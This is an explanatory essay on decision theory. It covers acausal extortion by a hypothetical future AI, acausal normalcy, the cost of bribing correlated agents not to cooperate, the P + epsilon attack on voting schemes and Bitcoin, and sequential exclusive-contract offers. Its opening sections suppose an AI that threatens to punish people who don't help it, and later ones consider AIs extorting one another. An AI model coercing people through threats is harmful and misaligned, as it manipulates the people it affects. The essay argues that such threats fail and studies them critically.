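Suppose there are a million targets, of whom 2 percent obey a bluff and 2.001 percent obey a real threat. By making the threat real, the AI gains 10 more helpers and has to punish 979,990 people, or about 98,000 for each extra helper. If people can't tell a real threat from a bluff, the AI gains nothing by making the threat real.

A reader of Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) asked why the AI shouldn't torture people if this made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. Torture might be worthwhile for the AI if it used few enough resources and each helper were valuable enough, because a predictor doesn't have to be very accurate to influence an agent when the stakes are that uneven. But the prediction must depend at least a little on what the agent would do, and people get their picture of the basilisk from a blog post that would be the same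 even if every future AI were bluffing.

### What a human can know about such a mind

The AI would have a reason to punish a person only if she had modeled it in far more detail than any blog post provides. Raemon, one of the forum's moderators, thinks that simulating an AI well enough to make a specific conditional deal with it might take at least a planet-sized brain. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of such blackmail even on purpose.

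Two advanced AIs might be able to understand each other this well if both wanted to cooperate, since each would have a reason to study the other and to make itself easy to read. The target of a threat has the opposite motive, because learning to tell a real threat from a bluff would only give the threatener a reason to make the threat real. A commenter on Raemon's essay adds that understanding a decision theory is different from implementing it. Someone can follow every step of an argument about FDT and still make choices in the ordinary human way.

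The threatener must know something about the target too. Records of who donated wouldn't be enough for a future AI on Earth, because some people donate for other reasons and others refuse without ever having heard of the threat. The AI would have to reconstruct what each person had thought about the threat, and whether she would have acted differently if the AI had been bluffing. A superintelligent AI with good records might manage some of this. An alien with no information about Earth could only consider all the minds that might exist, and any actual person would be a very small part of them.

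Raemon writes that about once a month the forum's moderators meet a new user who is distressed about acausal extortion, and that explanations rarely satisfy these users because they can always ask about another case. Raemon thinks many are caught in a loop of anxiety, and suggests that they think about something else or talk to a friend or therapist. The decision theory supports this advice. If such threats don't work on humans, these users have no problem to solve, and if some version could work, studying it closely would be the most likely way to become vulnerable to it.

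### Ignoring the threat

If the earlier premises were true, and the AI and its targets could predict each other, a policy of refusal would protect the targets by removing the reason to threaten them, as it does with the mechanical blackmailer. Yudkowsky's angry 2010 comment described what he called an obvious equilibrium, in which agents accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at blackmail.

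He admitted that nobody had proved this formally. LessWrong's article likewise says that no one has shown whether theories like FDT ever give in to blackmail, or worked out how to define an equilibrium without blackmail. It adds that giving in would suggest that such a theory isn't the right theory of rational choice. An agent that can keep a promise even when doing so leaves it worse off may therefore be able to carry out a threat that does the same, but it doesn't follow that the agent would give in to such a threat.

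Ignoring an imagined threat is also easier than refusing a real letter. When a mechanical blackmailer makes a mistake, its victim knows that the program is running, whereas someone who has only imagined a threatener has no evidence that one exists. A stubborn threatener, which has committed to punish refusers whatever it predicts, would still be a danger to that person. But it would have committed in the hope that people would give in, and it can't show its commitment to people who can't see it.

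### Many simulations, or a few who give in

People who think such threats work can avoid relying on the past by adding simulations to the argument. The threatener simulates many copies of the target and punishes the copies that refuse. The target can't tell whether she is the original or a copy, and if she is a copy, refusing will cause her own punishment. Even a selfish agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) might then obey.

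The number of copies appears to make up for how unlikely the story is. Suppose such a threatener has a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and would run a billion copies of her if it did. The expected number of copies is 1,000, against one original. If she weights each possibility by how many people would be in her position, she should be 99.9 percent confident that she is a copy. But if she instead multiplies the chance that the threatener exists by the chance that she is a copy if it does, the result is about one in a million. The argument depends on the first method, and philosophers disagree about which is right.

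Running more copies also takes more computing power. An original can't count the copies, so she would be just as unsure whether she was one if the threatener ran none but seemed likely to run a billion. The threatener must also know enough about her to make convincing copies, and must benefit from what the original does, even though she may be in a part of the universe it can never reach. She still has to guess what it wants, and consider that other simulators may want the opposite.

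In one variant, the threatener is a human or an alien who controls a powerful AI. A person might be able to model a mind like her own, even if she can't model the AI. This makes Yudkowsky's obstacle smaller, but she still wouldn't know whether the alien exists, what it values or whether it is bluffing. She knows that other humans exist, but they are hard to predict even when she has met them.

Another defence is that the threatener needs only a few people to give in. No human can be certain of keeping a resolution, and among a great many people, or slightly different copies of one person, some will probably obey. If the threatener gains 1,000 times as much from one person's obedience as it loses by punishing one person, threatening everyone might benefit it as long as more than one person in 1,001 obeys. Those who refuse could then suffer because others obey, as happened when Alice couldn't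 tell her victims apart.

The best argument for taking such threats seriously is a calculation that doesn't require anyone in particular to give in. But the calculation counts everyone who obeys, when the threatener should count only those who would not have obeyed a bluff. If one person in 1,001 is so frightened by the idea that she will obey in any case, the threatener can have her help without punishing anyone. To justify punishing the other thousand, it needs people who can predict it well enough to tell that it is serious, and who then choose to obey.

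### Critch on acausal normalcy

All these stories involve one target and one threatener. In "Acausal normalcy", the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that this is the wrong way to think about influence between agents who can't communicate. In his view, if any such agents exist, there are probably many, and a civilisation would do better to work out what they broadly agree on than to bargain with each separately.

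In the usual story, two civilisations simulate each other until they reach a deal in which one makes beautiful paperclips and the other gives some animals happy lives. Critch thinks that simulation takes a lot of computation, and that formal arguments would take less because they can refer to each other without an endless regress. One of his examples is a short theorem called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that a group follows some norm. Suppose it is provable that the group will follow the norm if the group can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". If x is provable, that conditional is provable too, so the group follows the norm and x is true. This reasoning proves the conditional, so the group can prove it and therefore follows the norm.

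Critch also argues that civilisations can help decide which norms exist, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. He compares this to moral philosophy, in which people reflect on what reflective beings should do. He expects many of the resulting norms to be familiar, especially those about respecting boundaries and asking for consent.

Powerful agents might plausibly adopt a norm against extortion. LessWrong's article calls an agent that threatens to bring about the opposite of what its target values a "utility function inverter". Yudkowsky thinks sane agents would oppose such agents, because nobody wants to live in a reality where negotiations regularly work that way. He suggests destroying them without inverting their values in return. If enough powerful agents adopted such a norm, a threatener would have more to lose from them than it could gain from one frightened human.

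This argument gives some reason for hope, but it isn't a proof. A very powerful agent might need little from the others, and the norms might protect only those who take part in making them. Raemon thinks humans probably can't take part yet, and that if they could, they would be like a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover these norms and obey them automatically.

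The norms may matter more once advanced AIs exist. Another commenter on Raemon's essay agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens once such AIs are here, whether or not they have good goals. AIs that can model one another closely could tell a real threat from a bluff, so human ignorance would no longer be an obstacle to extortion.

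## What it costs to pay many agents not to cooperate

An outsider can try to change how a group behaves by offering its members money instead of threatening them. For example, copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each treats its own choice as a sign of what the other will do. An outsider who loses when they cooperate might pay each of them to defect. This outsider is a principal, a party that pays agents to change how they treat one another, and the payment is a bribe.

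### The price of one agent

Suppose N agents each decide, without communicating, whether to contribute to a common project. An agent that contributes loses c and gives g to each of the others, so it would be better off by c if it didn't contribute, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes, each agent loses c and gains (N − 1)g, which may be far more than c.

Let r be how much one agent's contributing raises the probability that another contributes. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* measures acausal influence this way, as a difference between two conditional probabilities. If agent A thinks agent B will contribute with probability 0.7 if A contributes and 0.5 if A doesn't, r is 0.2. For exact copies r is 1, and for agents whose choices are unrelated it is 0.

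An EDT agent that contributes should expect r(N − 1) more of the others to contribute than if it held back. They bring it r(N − 1)g, while its own contribution costs c. If a principal offers b to any agent that holds back, contributing also means giving up b. The agent therefore takes the money when

b > r(N − 1)g − c.

If the right-hand side is negative, the agent wasn't going to contribute anyway, and the principal doesn't have to pay it.

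With 100 agents, a cost of 1 and a gift of 0.1 to each of the others, the principal must offer slightly more than these amounts:

| r | Price per agent | Price for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 890 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 395 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 98 |
| Below about 0.101 | 0 | 0 |

A CDT agent takes the other agents' behaviour as given, so it ignores r however similar they are. It never contributes, so nobody needs to bribe it. Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, however, that some variants of CDT do recommend cooperating with a copy, and agents that follow those variants would need a bribe. An FDT agent counts only the agents whose choices depend on the same procedure as its own. If 100 agents tend to agree just because they grew up in the same town, bribing them might be expensive if they follow EDT but unnecessary if they follow FDT.

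Exact copies either all contribute or all take the bribe. Each gains 8.9 if they all contribute, so the principal has to pay each of them the full 8.9 to hold back. The copies end up no worse off than before.

Less similar agents can lose far more than they are paid. If r is 0.2 and all 100 would otherwise have contributed, the principal eliminates gains of 890 by paying a little over 98. Each agent gives up 8.9 and gets about 0.98. Each would like the others to refuse the bribe, but refusing costs an agent money and mainly benefits the others, so the bribe just makes contributing more expensive.

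The relevant r is the one for the agents' decision whether to take the money. People who all give to charity out of habit may differ widely in how they respond to a bribe.

The formula doesn't include the number of agents who would contribute anyway. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* explains why, using the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. According to the paper, Alice should cooperate only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that her decision and Bob's are bound to match. The chance that Bob would cooperate independently cancels out, because his cooperation adds 3 to her payoff whatever she does.

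If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, Bob's cooperation is worth more to Alice when she defects than when she cooperates, so her price for defecting now depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to cooperate if he decides independently. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that their decisions are bound to match. Her price is then 1.4 if she thinks an independent Bob would certainly defect, and 1.2 if she thinks he would certainly cooperate.

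Training can also change how agents reason. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the language model Kimi plays a game in which it can give up one point so that its copy gets two. A copy that reasons evidentially would want more than one point to defect, while one that reasons causally would defect without a bribe. Kimi came to favour causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in such games. Someone who controls agents' training may therefore be able to reduce the bribe they need to defect.

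### Who would pay, and whom

A principal is usually willing to pay agents to stop cooperating only if their cooperation harms it. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden describes three people who each have a button. The first two are potential partners. When either of them presses, the presser and the third person each lose $1, and the other partner gains $3. If both partners press, each gains a net $2 and the third person loses $2. Pressing the third person's button costs him $1 and gives each partner $1.

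Finnveden uses the example to show that there may be no compromise that satisfies all three. But the third person could also leave his own button alone and act as a principal, paying the partners cash not to press theirs. He would pay up to $2 in total to stop both. If the partners are exact copies, they want $2 each, which is more than he would pay. If pressing makes each only 50 percentage points more confident that the other will press, the price falls to $0.50 each, and he can stop them both for a little over $1. He breaks even when this increase in confidence, r, is two thirds.

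Agents who cooperate on unequal terms can be even cheaper to bribe. In another of Finnveden's games, Alice can give up only $1, which becomes $5 for Bob, while Bob can send Alice as much as he likes. Again, each thinks that keeping to a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to keep to it. If Bob agrees to send $2.33, each expects to gain about $0.17 by keeping to the deal, so a principal can undo it with bribes slightly above that.

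A principal may also waste money on agents that would not have cooperated anyway. Suppose 50 of the 100 agents above are exact copies of each other and the other 50 follow CDT. Each copy's choice is evidence about only 49 others, so its price is 4.9 − 1 = 3.9, and bribing all the copies costs 195. If the principal can't tell the two groups apart and must make everyone the same offer, it pays 390.

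Some agents may stop cooperating with the whole group even if nobody bribes them. Treutlein studies cooperation between distant civilisations that can't communicate but reason alike. He finds that a compromise can be unstable, because some civilisations may do better by cooperating only with each other.

Larger groups cost more per agent to bribe if each contribution still gives g to everyone. Going from 100 exact copies to 1,000 raises the price per agent from 8.9 to 98.9, and the total from 890 to 98,900. If each contribution instead provides a fixed benefit of about 10, split among the other agents, the price per agent hardly changes as the group grows.

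Finnveden argues that evidence about how similar agents are can raise or lower their estimates of r but doesn't tend to do either on average, so a principal can't count on saving money by showing the agents how different they are. Suppose r is 0.2, and a test is equally likely to show that it is really 0 or 0.4. The price after the test is either 0 or 2.96, an average of 1.48, compared with 0.98 before it. The average rises because the price can't go below zero. The test helps a principal who can walk away if the price turns out to be high, but not one who is determined to pay every agent. Evidence about what other agents have already chosen works differently, and it matters most when a principal approaches the agents one at a time.

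### Paying only a lone defector

So far the principal has offered a flat bribe, paying every agent that defects. It could instead promise to pay an agent only for defecting while the other cooperates. If both defect, the principal gets what it wanted and owes nothing.

In the two-player game, suppose each agent thinks the other will match its choice 90 percent of the time. If it cooperates, it expects 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. If it defects, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3. A flat bribe must exceed the difference, 1.4. A bribe paid only to a lone defector must exceed 14, because an agent that defects expects to collect it only one time in ten.

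| Chance of matching | Flat bribe must exceed | Lone-defector bribe must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 99% | 1.94 | 194 |
| 100% | 2 | No amount is enough |

If the agents' beliefs are accurate, the two bribes have the same expected cost per defecting agent, because paying 14 one time in ten costs 1.4 on average. But the budget, meaning the amount the agents must believe the principal can pay, is 2.8 for flat bribes to both agents and 14 for the promise to a lone defector, even though that promise never requires paying both agents at once.

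The lone-defector bribe is cheaper if the agents are more similar than they realise. Suppose they expect to match 90 percent of the time but really match 99 percent. A promise of slightly more than 14 still persuades them and costs the principal about 0.14 per defector. If they really match only 80 percent of the time, the same promise costs about 2.8 per defector, twice as much as a flat bribe. So a principal should prefer the lone-defector bribe only if it knows the agents' similarity better than they do.

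The promise doesn't tempt exact copies, because if one defects, so does the other, and neither is ever a lone defector. They can see this in advance, so they compare a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperate even if the principal promises a billion.

That changes if the copies can choose at random, each with its own coin or die. Suppose each defects with probability q, and the principal promises B to a lone defector. Each copy's expected payoff is

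3 − 2q + Bq(1 − q).

If the promised bribe B is no more than 2, the copies do best to cooperate every time. If B is 14, they do best to defect with probability 3/7, which gives each of them about 5.57 instead of 3. The principal then pays about 6.86 on average, and each copy still cooperates more often than not. However large B is, their best probability of defecting, q, stays below one half. A flat bribe of slightly more than 2 each would have made both copies defect every time, for a total of a little over 4.

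### Promises that nobody collects

With causal reasoners, a promise can work without costing anything. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who can influence a game only by promising to pay players for particular outcomes. He can't change the rules, punish anyone or take away any of the players' options. They assume that players avoid dominated strategies, where one strategy dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other players do and better in at least one case. A set of promises is a "k-implementation" if it leaves players with only the outcomes the outsider wants and he pays at most k in total for any of those outcomes.

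In one example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on a provider gets 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. An outsider wants them to choose different providers. He promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one.

| | Second chooses fast | Second chooses slow |
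|---|---|---|
| First chooses fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The first agent now does better with the fast provider, and the second with the slow provider, whatever the other agent does. They end up in the top right cell, where he owes neither of them anything.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the minimum cost of bringing about a particular outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. An outcome is therefore free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, because no player gains by deviating alone. The outsider then only needs to promise each player a large enough payment for the cases in which somebody else deviates.

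Mutual defection is already the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so causal reasoners defect without any promise of payment. Getting both to cooperate costs 2, because each could gain 1 by defecting. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why paying only for mutual cooperation may not be enough. An agent that expects the other to defect would still defect, so the principal must also promise to pay a lone cooperator. If both then cooperate, the principal doesn't have to pay that part of the promise.

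The payer can even be one of the players. *It Pays to Pay in Bi-Matrix Games* (Gupta and Schewe, 2015) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each prisoner loses 8 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate, while a lone defector loses nothing. If one prisoner can commit to cooperating, she only has to pay the other 1 to cooperate too. She then loses 2 and the other loses nothing, so both are much better off than if they had both defected.

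The costs are reversed for correlated agents who follow EDT. The table gives the total a principal must pay in the two-player game, ignoring the small extra amount needed to break a tie.

| | To make both cooperate | To make both defect, with flat bribes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agents | 2 | 0 |
| EDT agents who match 90% of the time | 0 | 2.8 |
| EDT agents who are exact copies | 0 | 4 |

The theorem about free outcomes doesn't apply to copies who cooperate, because cooperation is a dominated strategy. Showing that it is dominated requires holding the other player's choice fixed while varying one's own, and agents who treat their choices as evidence about each other don't reason that way.

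The results also require that the principal can see what the players do and that the players trust him to pay. Agents may find it hard to trust someone they can't observe, such as a party that might be simulating them. Private information can also prevent the principal from getting the choices he wants. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player should choose U in one situation and D in another, but the principal can't tell which situation the player is in. No set of promises gets both choices, whatever his budget, because he must promise at least 7 more for U than for D to get U in the first situation, and at least 1 more for D than for U to get D in the second.

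### The P + epsilon attack

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to take over a vote with a promise that the attacker never has to keep. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The attack targets SchellingCoin, a proposed scheme for establishing facts by vote. Each participant votes 1 for true or 0 for false. Those who vote with the majority receive P, and the rest receive nothing. A participant who expects the others to vote honestly therefore earns more by voting honestly too.

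Suppose the claim is false. An attacker who wants people to accept it promises that if the majority votes 0, he will pay P plus a small amount, ε, to everyone who voted 1. If the majority votes 1, he pays nothing.

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes 0 | P | P + ε |
| Majority votes 1 | 0 | P |

In either row, a voter now does better by voting 1. If everyone votes 1, the attacker wins and owes them nothing. He doesn't have to persuade the voters that he will win, since he bears the risk of losing.

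DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, turned this into a game with 99 players. Each player who votes with the majority gets 10. The attacker promises that if the attack fails, he will pay 11 to each player who voted for it. He needs a budget of 539, because at most 49 players can vote for an attack that fails. If the attack succeeds, he pays nothing and takes 1 from every player, for a total of 99.

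A reader, Woett, objected that voting for the attack isn't a dominant strategy. If the other 98 players are evenly split, the last voter decides the result, and she gets 10 by defeating the attack and 9 by supporting it. A vote of 50 to 49 against the attack is also an equilibrium, in which the attacker pays out his whole budget. Buterin replied in DanielVarga's discussion that such a fine balance couldn't last among many confused and error-prone voters, and that he preferred to treat the chance of casting the deciding vote as zero. This seems reasonable for a large vote, but much less so for a committee of five.

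DanielVarga made a more fundamental objection. Superrational voters, who expect the others to reach the same conclusion as they do, are safe from the attack. If 99 exact copies vote honestly, they get 10 each. If they all support the attack, it succeeds and they get 9 each. They never support an attack that fails, so the promise of 11 is worth nothing to them. (In Buterin's simpler version they would get P in both cases, so they would also need some reason to prefer the truth.)

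Voters can resist without being exact copies, but they have to be very alike. Suppose a voter thinks the majority will match her vote with probability m, whichever way she votes. Voting honestly is worth 11m − 1, and supporting the attack is worth 11 − 2m. She resists only if m is above 12/13, or about 92 percent. If m is 99 percent, the attacker would have to promise more than 98 instead of 11, which raises his budget from 539 to more than 4,800.

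Copies that randomize independently can earn more than they would by all resisting the attack. FeepingCreature, another participant in the discussion, suggested that each voter support the attack 49 percent of the time, so that it would probably fail and many would collect the bribe. Buterin agreed that the superrational strategy is to support it with a probability approaching one half. That works in an enormous group, but if 99 voters each supported the attack 49 percent of the time, it would succeed about 42 percent of the time and they would average about 7.9 each. They earn the most by each supporting it a little over a third of the time. The attack then almost always fails, the voters average about 10.3 each, and the attacker pays nearly 400 in total.

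Buterin had considered a similar defence for ordinary voters and found a flaw. A voter who gains by supporting the attack slightly more often gains even more by supporting it every time. If everyone reasons this way, the attack succeeds and the attacker pays nothing. Copies avoid this problem because none can change its policy alone.

Buterin also discusses ways to protect a vote when the voters aren't alike. Paul Sztorc proposed one in which each voter puts down a deposit, and minority voters lose more of it the closer the vote is. If the deposit is 1,000 and voters stand to lose all of it, the attacker has to promise each of them more than 1,010, which raises the budget he needs to almost 50,000. He still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, so deposits protect the vote only if nobody has that much money or voters don't believe that he has it.

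Another defence lets each round of voting decide who gets the rewards for the previous round, so the attacker has to corrupt every later round too. But if he actually pays everyone in one distant round, voters in the round before will expect him to win it, which gives them a reason to support him. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. Corrupting thousands of rounds therefore costs him little more than corrupting one.

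*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that the original scheme may be somewhat resistant even without such additions. A rival bidder would make the attack harder. Suppose a bidder who wants the truth to win promises 11 to each honest voter if the attack succeeds. In DanielVarga's game, an honest voter then gets 10 when the attack succeeds, and a supporter of the attack gets 9. When the attack fails, a supporter still gets 11 and an honest voter 10. Everyone now wants to be in the minority, and the bidder whose side loses has to pay everyone who voted for that side. Either promise alone would have cost nothing, but together they could cost one of the bidders up to 539.

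Buterin applies the same attack to Bitcoin. Miners run computers that add payment records to a shared history, and at the time they earned 25 bitcoins for each addition to the version that others accepted. An attacker who wants to reverse his own payments could start a rival version and promise miners 25.01 bitcoins for each addition to it if that version loses. Miners have no deposits at risk, so Buterin concludes that Bitcoin has virtually no margin of safety in theory. He acknowledges that it has survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of success.

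Even an attacker who does pay may spend less than Budish's upper limit on the cost of bribing miners, which equals what they expect to lose if the attack succeeds. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* shows that the cost can be much lower when there are many small miners, because each has little effect on the result and most of the damage falls on others. Suppose a successful attack would cost each of 100 miners 50, and each thinks that joining raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Each will join for just over 0.50, so the attacker causes losses of 5,000 for about 50. If the miners were exact copies, each would expect its decision to determine whether the attack succeeded and would demand the full 50, so the attacker would have to pay Budish's limit of 5,000.

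### Bounties for betraying a partner

When a group's cooperation harms everyone else, the public benefits from breaking it up. Cooter and Garoupa (2014), in *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes*, propose that the state offer an amnesty and a bounty to the first partner in a crime who secures the other's punishment. If the bounty exceeds the bribe, a corrupt official gains more by confessing than by keeping the bribe. Anyone thinking of bribing him can foresee this and can't trust him, so nobody pays bribes. Their earlier version, *The Virtuous Circle of Distrust*, describes this as turning a game of cooperation into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

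As with the P + epsilon attack, the state needs a credible budget but may never spend it, because if the bounty works there are no crimes to report. If both partners rush to confess, though, the state still pays whoever is first. Exact copies can never collect a bribe for defecting alone, but each has an even chance of collecting this bounty when both confess.

Suppose each partner gains 100 if neither confesses. The first to confess gives up the 100 and receives a bounty of B, while the other loses the 100 and pays a fine of 200. If both try to confess, each has an even chance of being first. A causal reasoner who expects his partner to stay silent will confess if B is above 100. If he expects his partner to confess, he does better by trying to confess first, whatever the bounty. A bounty slightly above 100 is therefore enough to persuade him in either case.

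Partners who are exact copies get 100 each if they stay silent and 0.5B − 100 each if they race to confess, so the bounty B must exceed 400 to make them confess. If partners expect to make the same choice only 90 percent of the time, the bounty must exceed about 291. Real criminals are seldom this similar, and their trust in each other probably depends more on reputation and fear of revenge, which these figures don't include.

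A large bounty could also tempt two partners to commit the crime just so that one can report the other, then share what is left of the bounty after paying the fine. In this example, that becomes profitable once the bounty exceeds 200. If the bounty is large enough to make exact copies betray each other, they would earn at least as much from a staged betrayal as they could have made from the crime.

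## Why offers made one after another may fail

So far the principal has made its offers to everyone at once, but it could approach agents one at a time and let each see how the earlier ones answered. Economists have studied this mostly in markets, where it can save the principal a lot of money because each acceptance weakens the remaining agents' position. Agents who reason alike can sometimes prevent this, depending on how many of the others they take into account when they choose.

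### Signing up customers one at a time

Suppose a monopolist has three customers, and a rival will enter the market only if at least two of them are free to buy from it. If the rival enters, each free customer saves 10 through lower prices. The monopolist earns 8 from each customer who has no alternative. Before the rival decides, the monopolist asks the customers to sign contracts promising not to buy from anyone else, and two signatures are enough to keep the rival out.

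Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that exclusive contracts would cost a monopolist too much. For example, a customer who loses 10 by signing will want at least 10 in return, but her signature is worth only 8 to the monopolist. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) accepts this argument for markets where one free customer is enough to attract a rival. But when the rival needs several customers, a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the rival will stay away whatever she does.

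If the monopolist must make everyone the same offer, compensating all three customers would cost 30 and bring in only 24. The customers may then all sign for nothing or all refuse, depending on what they expect of one another. A monopolist that can make different offers doesn't have to rely on those expectations, because it can pay two customers 10 each, get the third signature for nothing, and keep 4.

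Approaching the customers in turn is cheaper still. If the first customer refuses, the monopolist needs both of the others, and each can demand 10. It will pay both, because it spends 20 to earn 24. The first customer can foresee that the rival will stay out even if she refuses, so she signs without payment. If the second customer then refuses, the monopolist will pay the third 10 to protect the 16 it can earn from the second and third customers, so the second also signs without payment. All three customers lose 10, and the monopolist pays nothing.

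The monopolist still needs a budget of 20. With only 19, it could not afford both later signatures, so the first customer could bring the rival in by refusing. She would demand 10, leaving the monopolist with 9. The second customer could then also bring the rival in by refusing, and 9 would not be enough to persuade her to sign.

Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example with 100 customers. The monopolist needs 90 signatures, each customer stands to lose 14, and the monopolist can earn 10 from each. Compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it could earn. But it could compensate the first 70 in full for 980 and sign up the rest for nothing. After those 70 had signed, it would be willing to spend 280 on the last 20 signatures to protect 300 in profit, so none of the next ten customers could stop it by refusing.

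Following this reasoning back to the first customer shows that the monopolist doesn't have to pay even those 70. After nine refusals, it would still be worth paying 66 customers 14 each, or 924 in total. A customer approached before then can't keep the market open by refusing, so everyone signs for nothing. Segal and Whinston (2000) corrected the general condition for this to happen. In a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked them for improving the analysis but still held that such contracts are normally too expensive to be profitable, except under limited conditions.

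Laboratory experiments support the idea that making offers one after another helps the payer. In *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), sellers who approached buyers in turn kept the rival out significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once. In *Naked Exclusion* (2009), Landeo and Spier found that letting buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely if the seller had to make them all the same offer. When buyers could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make them different offers.

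Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, study a more general case, in which an agent's alternatives get better the more other agents remain free. They assume that agents never accept bad terms just because they failed to coordinate. If the principal can approach each agent only once, he first makes fairly good offers to several agents at the same time. He then approaches the rest one by one and offers them little more than the worst they could expect on their own, because the early acceptances have made independence less valuable.

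### Ten agents at a time

The 100 agents from the previous section are in a different position, because each treats its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. An agent that contributes loses 1 and gives 0.1 to each of the other 99, so exact copies that follow EDT and decide at the same time must each be offered 8.9 not to contribute. Suppose they instead decide in ten rounds of ten, and everyone can see what happened in earlier rounds.

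An agent in the last round already knows what 90 of the others have done. Its choice is evidence only about the nine others in its round, whose contributions would bring it 0.9. Holding back saves it 1, so it holds back even if nobody pays it. Agents in the ninth round can predict this, so they too count only the others in their own round and hold back. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each agent ends up with nothing instead of 8.9, and the principal doesn't pay anyone.

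The principal only had to make the agents decide in order and let them see the results, without offering a bribe. If they decided in rounds of twenty, each agent would expect 1.9 from the others in its round and would want 0.9 to hold back, so the principal would have to pay 90 in total.

The order matters less if there is no last agent. Finnveden describes Alice, Bob and Carol sitting in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that person has paid. The first to choose is picked at random and told yes or no with equal probability. Alice has little influence over the person on her right, who has usually chosen already. But her choice is still evidence about the person on her left, who has yet to choose and is the only one who can send her money. She may therefore pay, and so may the others.

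Finnveden points out that one-sided influence of this kind can support cooperation only in a closed circle or an endless line. With ten rounds, cooperation unravels backward from the last one. Suppose instead that each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. An agent in any round then expects an average of 90 more agents in later rounds. If it also expects them to choose as it does, its price is 8.9. Even a 10 percent chance of another round would be enough to make it contribute when nobody offers a bribe.

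### One policy for every round

Copies that choose a single policy for all ten rounds can resist the principal even when they know which round is the last. Suppose the principal offers 1 to each of the ten agents in the first round, and intends to make the same offer to ten more agents in each later round. If the agents' policy is to accept, all 100 accept, and each gets 1 instead of 8.9. So the first ten refuse, although each might have wanted the money if the other 90 were sure to keep contributing.

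A more elaborate policy would accept only in the first round. An updateless agent judges this policy as if it didn't yet know its place in the order. It has one chance in ten of being in the first round, where it would gain the bribe, b, and a further 0.1, since it would save 1 and lose 0.9 from the others in its round. In any later round it would lose 1, because ten agents would have stopped contributing. The policy is worthwhile only if

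0.1(b + 0.1) > 0.9 × 1,

which means that b must be more than 8.9. The principal therefore gets no discount for starting with a small group.

An agent that cares only about itself and already knows it is in the first round would find this exception very attractive. It would refuse only if it stuck to its earlier policy, like the hitchhiker who pays after reaching the city.

Agents that don't know their place in the order have to reason about every place they might occupy, whether or not they are updateless. Rasmusen and colleagues similarly argue that customers who know neither the order nor the earlier answers behave as if they were all deciding at once. For copies that follow EDT, hiding the order raises the price the principal must pay from nothing back to 8.9. The principal therefore has a reason to publish the order and the answers, while the agents have a reason to keep them secret.

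EDT agents might also protect themselves by committing in advance. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent designing its successor would want the successor to benefit the agents that the original was correlated with at the time, rather than cooperate based on the successor's own correlations. If all 100 agents make this choice before the first round, each counts the other 99, and their successors hold out for 8.9 each. An agent that waits until 90 others have answered would design a successor that holds back. Finnveden's argument assumes that agents learn nothing about each other's choices, so it is safer to apply it before the first round than once answers are coming in.

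### Holding out

The monopolist got its signatures without paying for them because no customer could stop it alone. *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal, 2022) studies the case where one customer can. It calls a customer a veto buyer if the monopolist needs that customer's signature to keep the rival out.

Suppose one customer buys three times as much as each of two small ones, and the rival will enter if it can sell to her. She would lose 30 by signing, and the monopolist could earn 24 from her and 8 from each of the others. If the monopolist makes all its offers at once, it pays her 30, earns 40 from the three customers and keeps 10.

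If the monopolist makes its offers one at a time, it can approach the small customers first. Each signs for nothing, knowing that if she refused, the monopolist would find it worthwhile to pay the large customer. But once both have signed, keeping the rival out would bring in only another 24, less than the 30 the large customer wants. The monopolist therefore doesn't pay her, and the rival enters. The monopolist has still made 16 from the two small customers, more than it would have made by excluding the rival. A principal that wanted the exclusion for its own sake would have failed, because each early agreement reduced what it could still gain by paying the large customer.

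Agents who aren't individually indispensable can also try to hold out for a better offer. In Genicot and Ray's model, agents can sometimes delay a principal who can approach them repeatedly, but they must eventually give in. However patient they are, their payoff stays below what they would have had if everyone had remained free.

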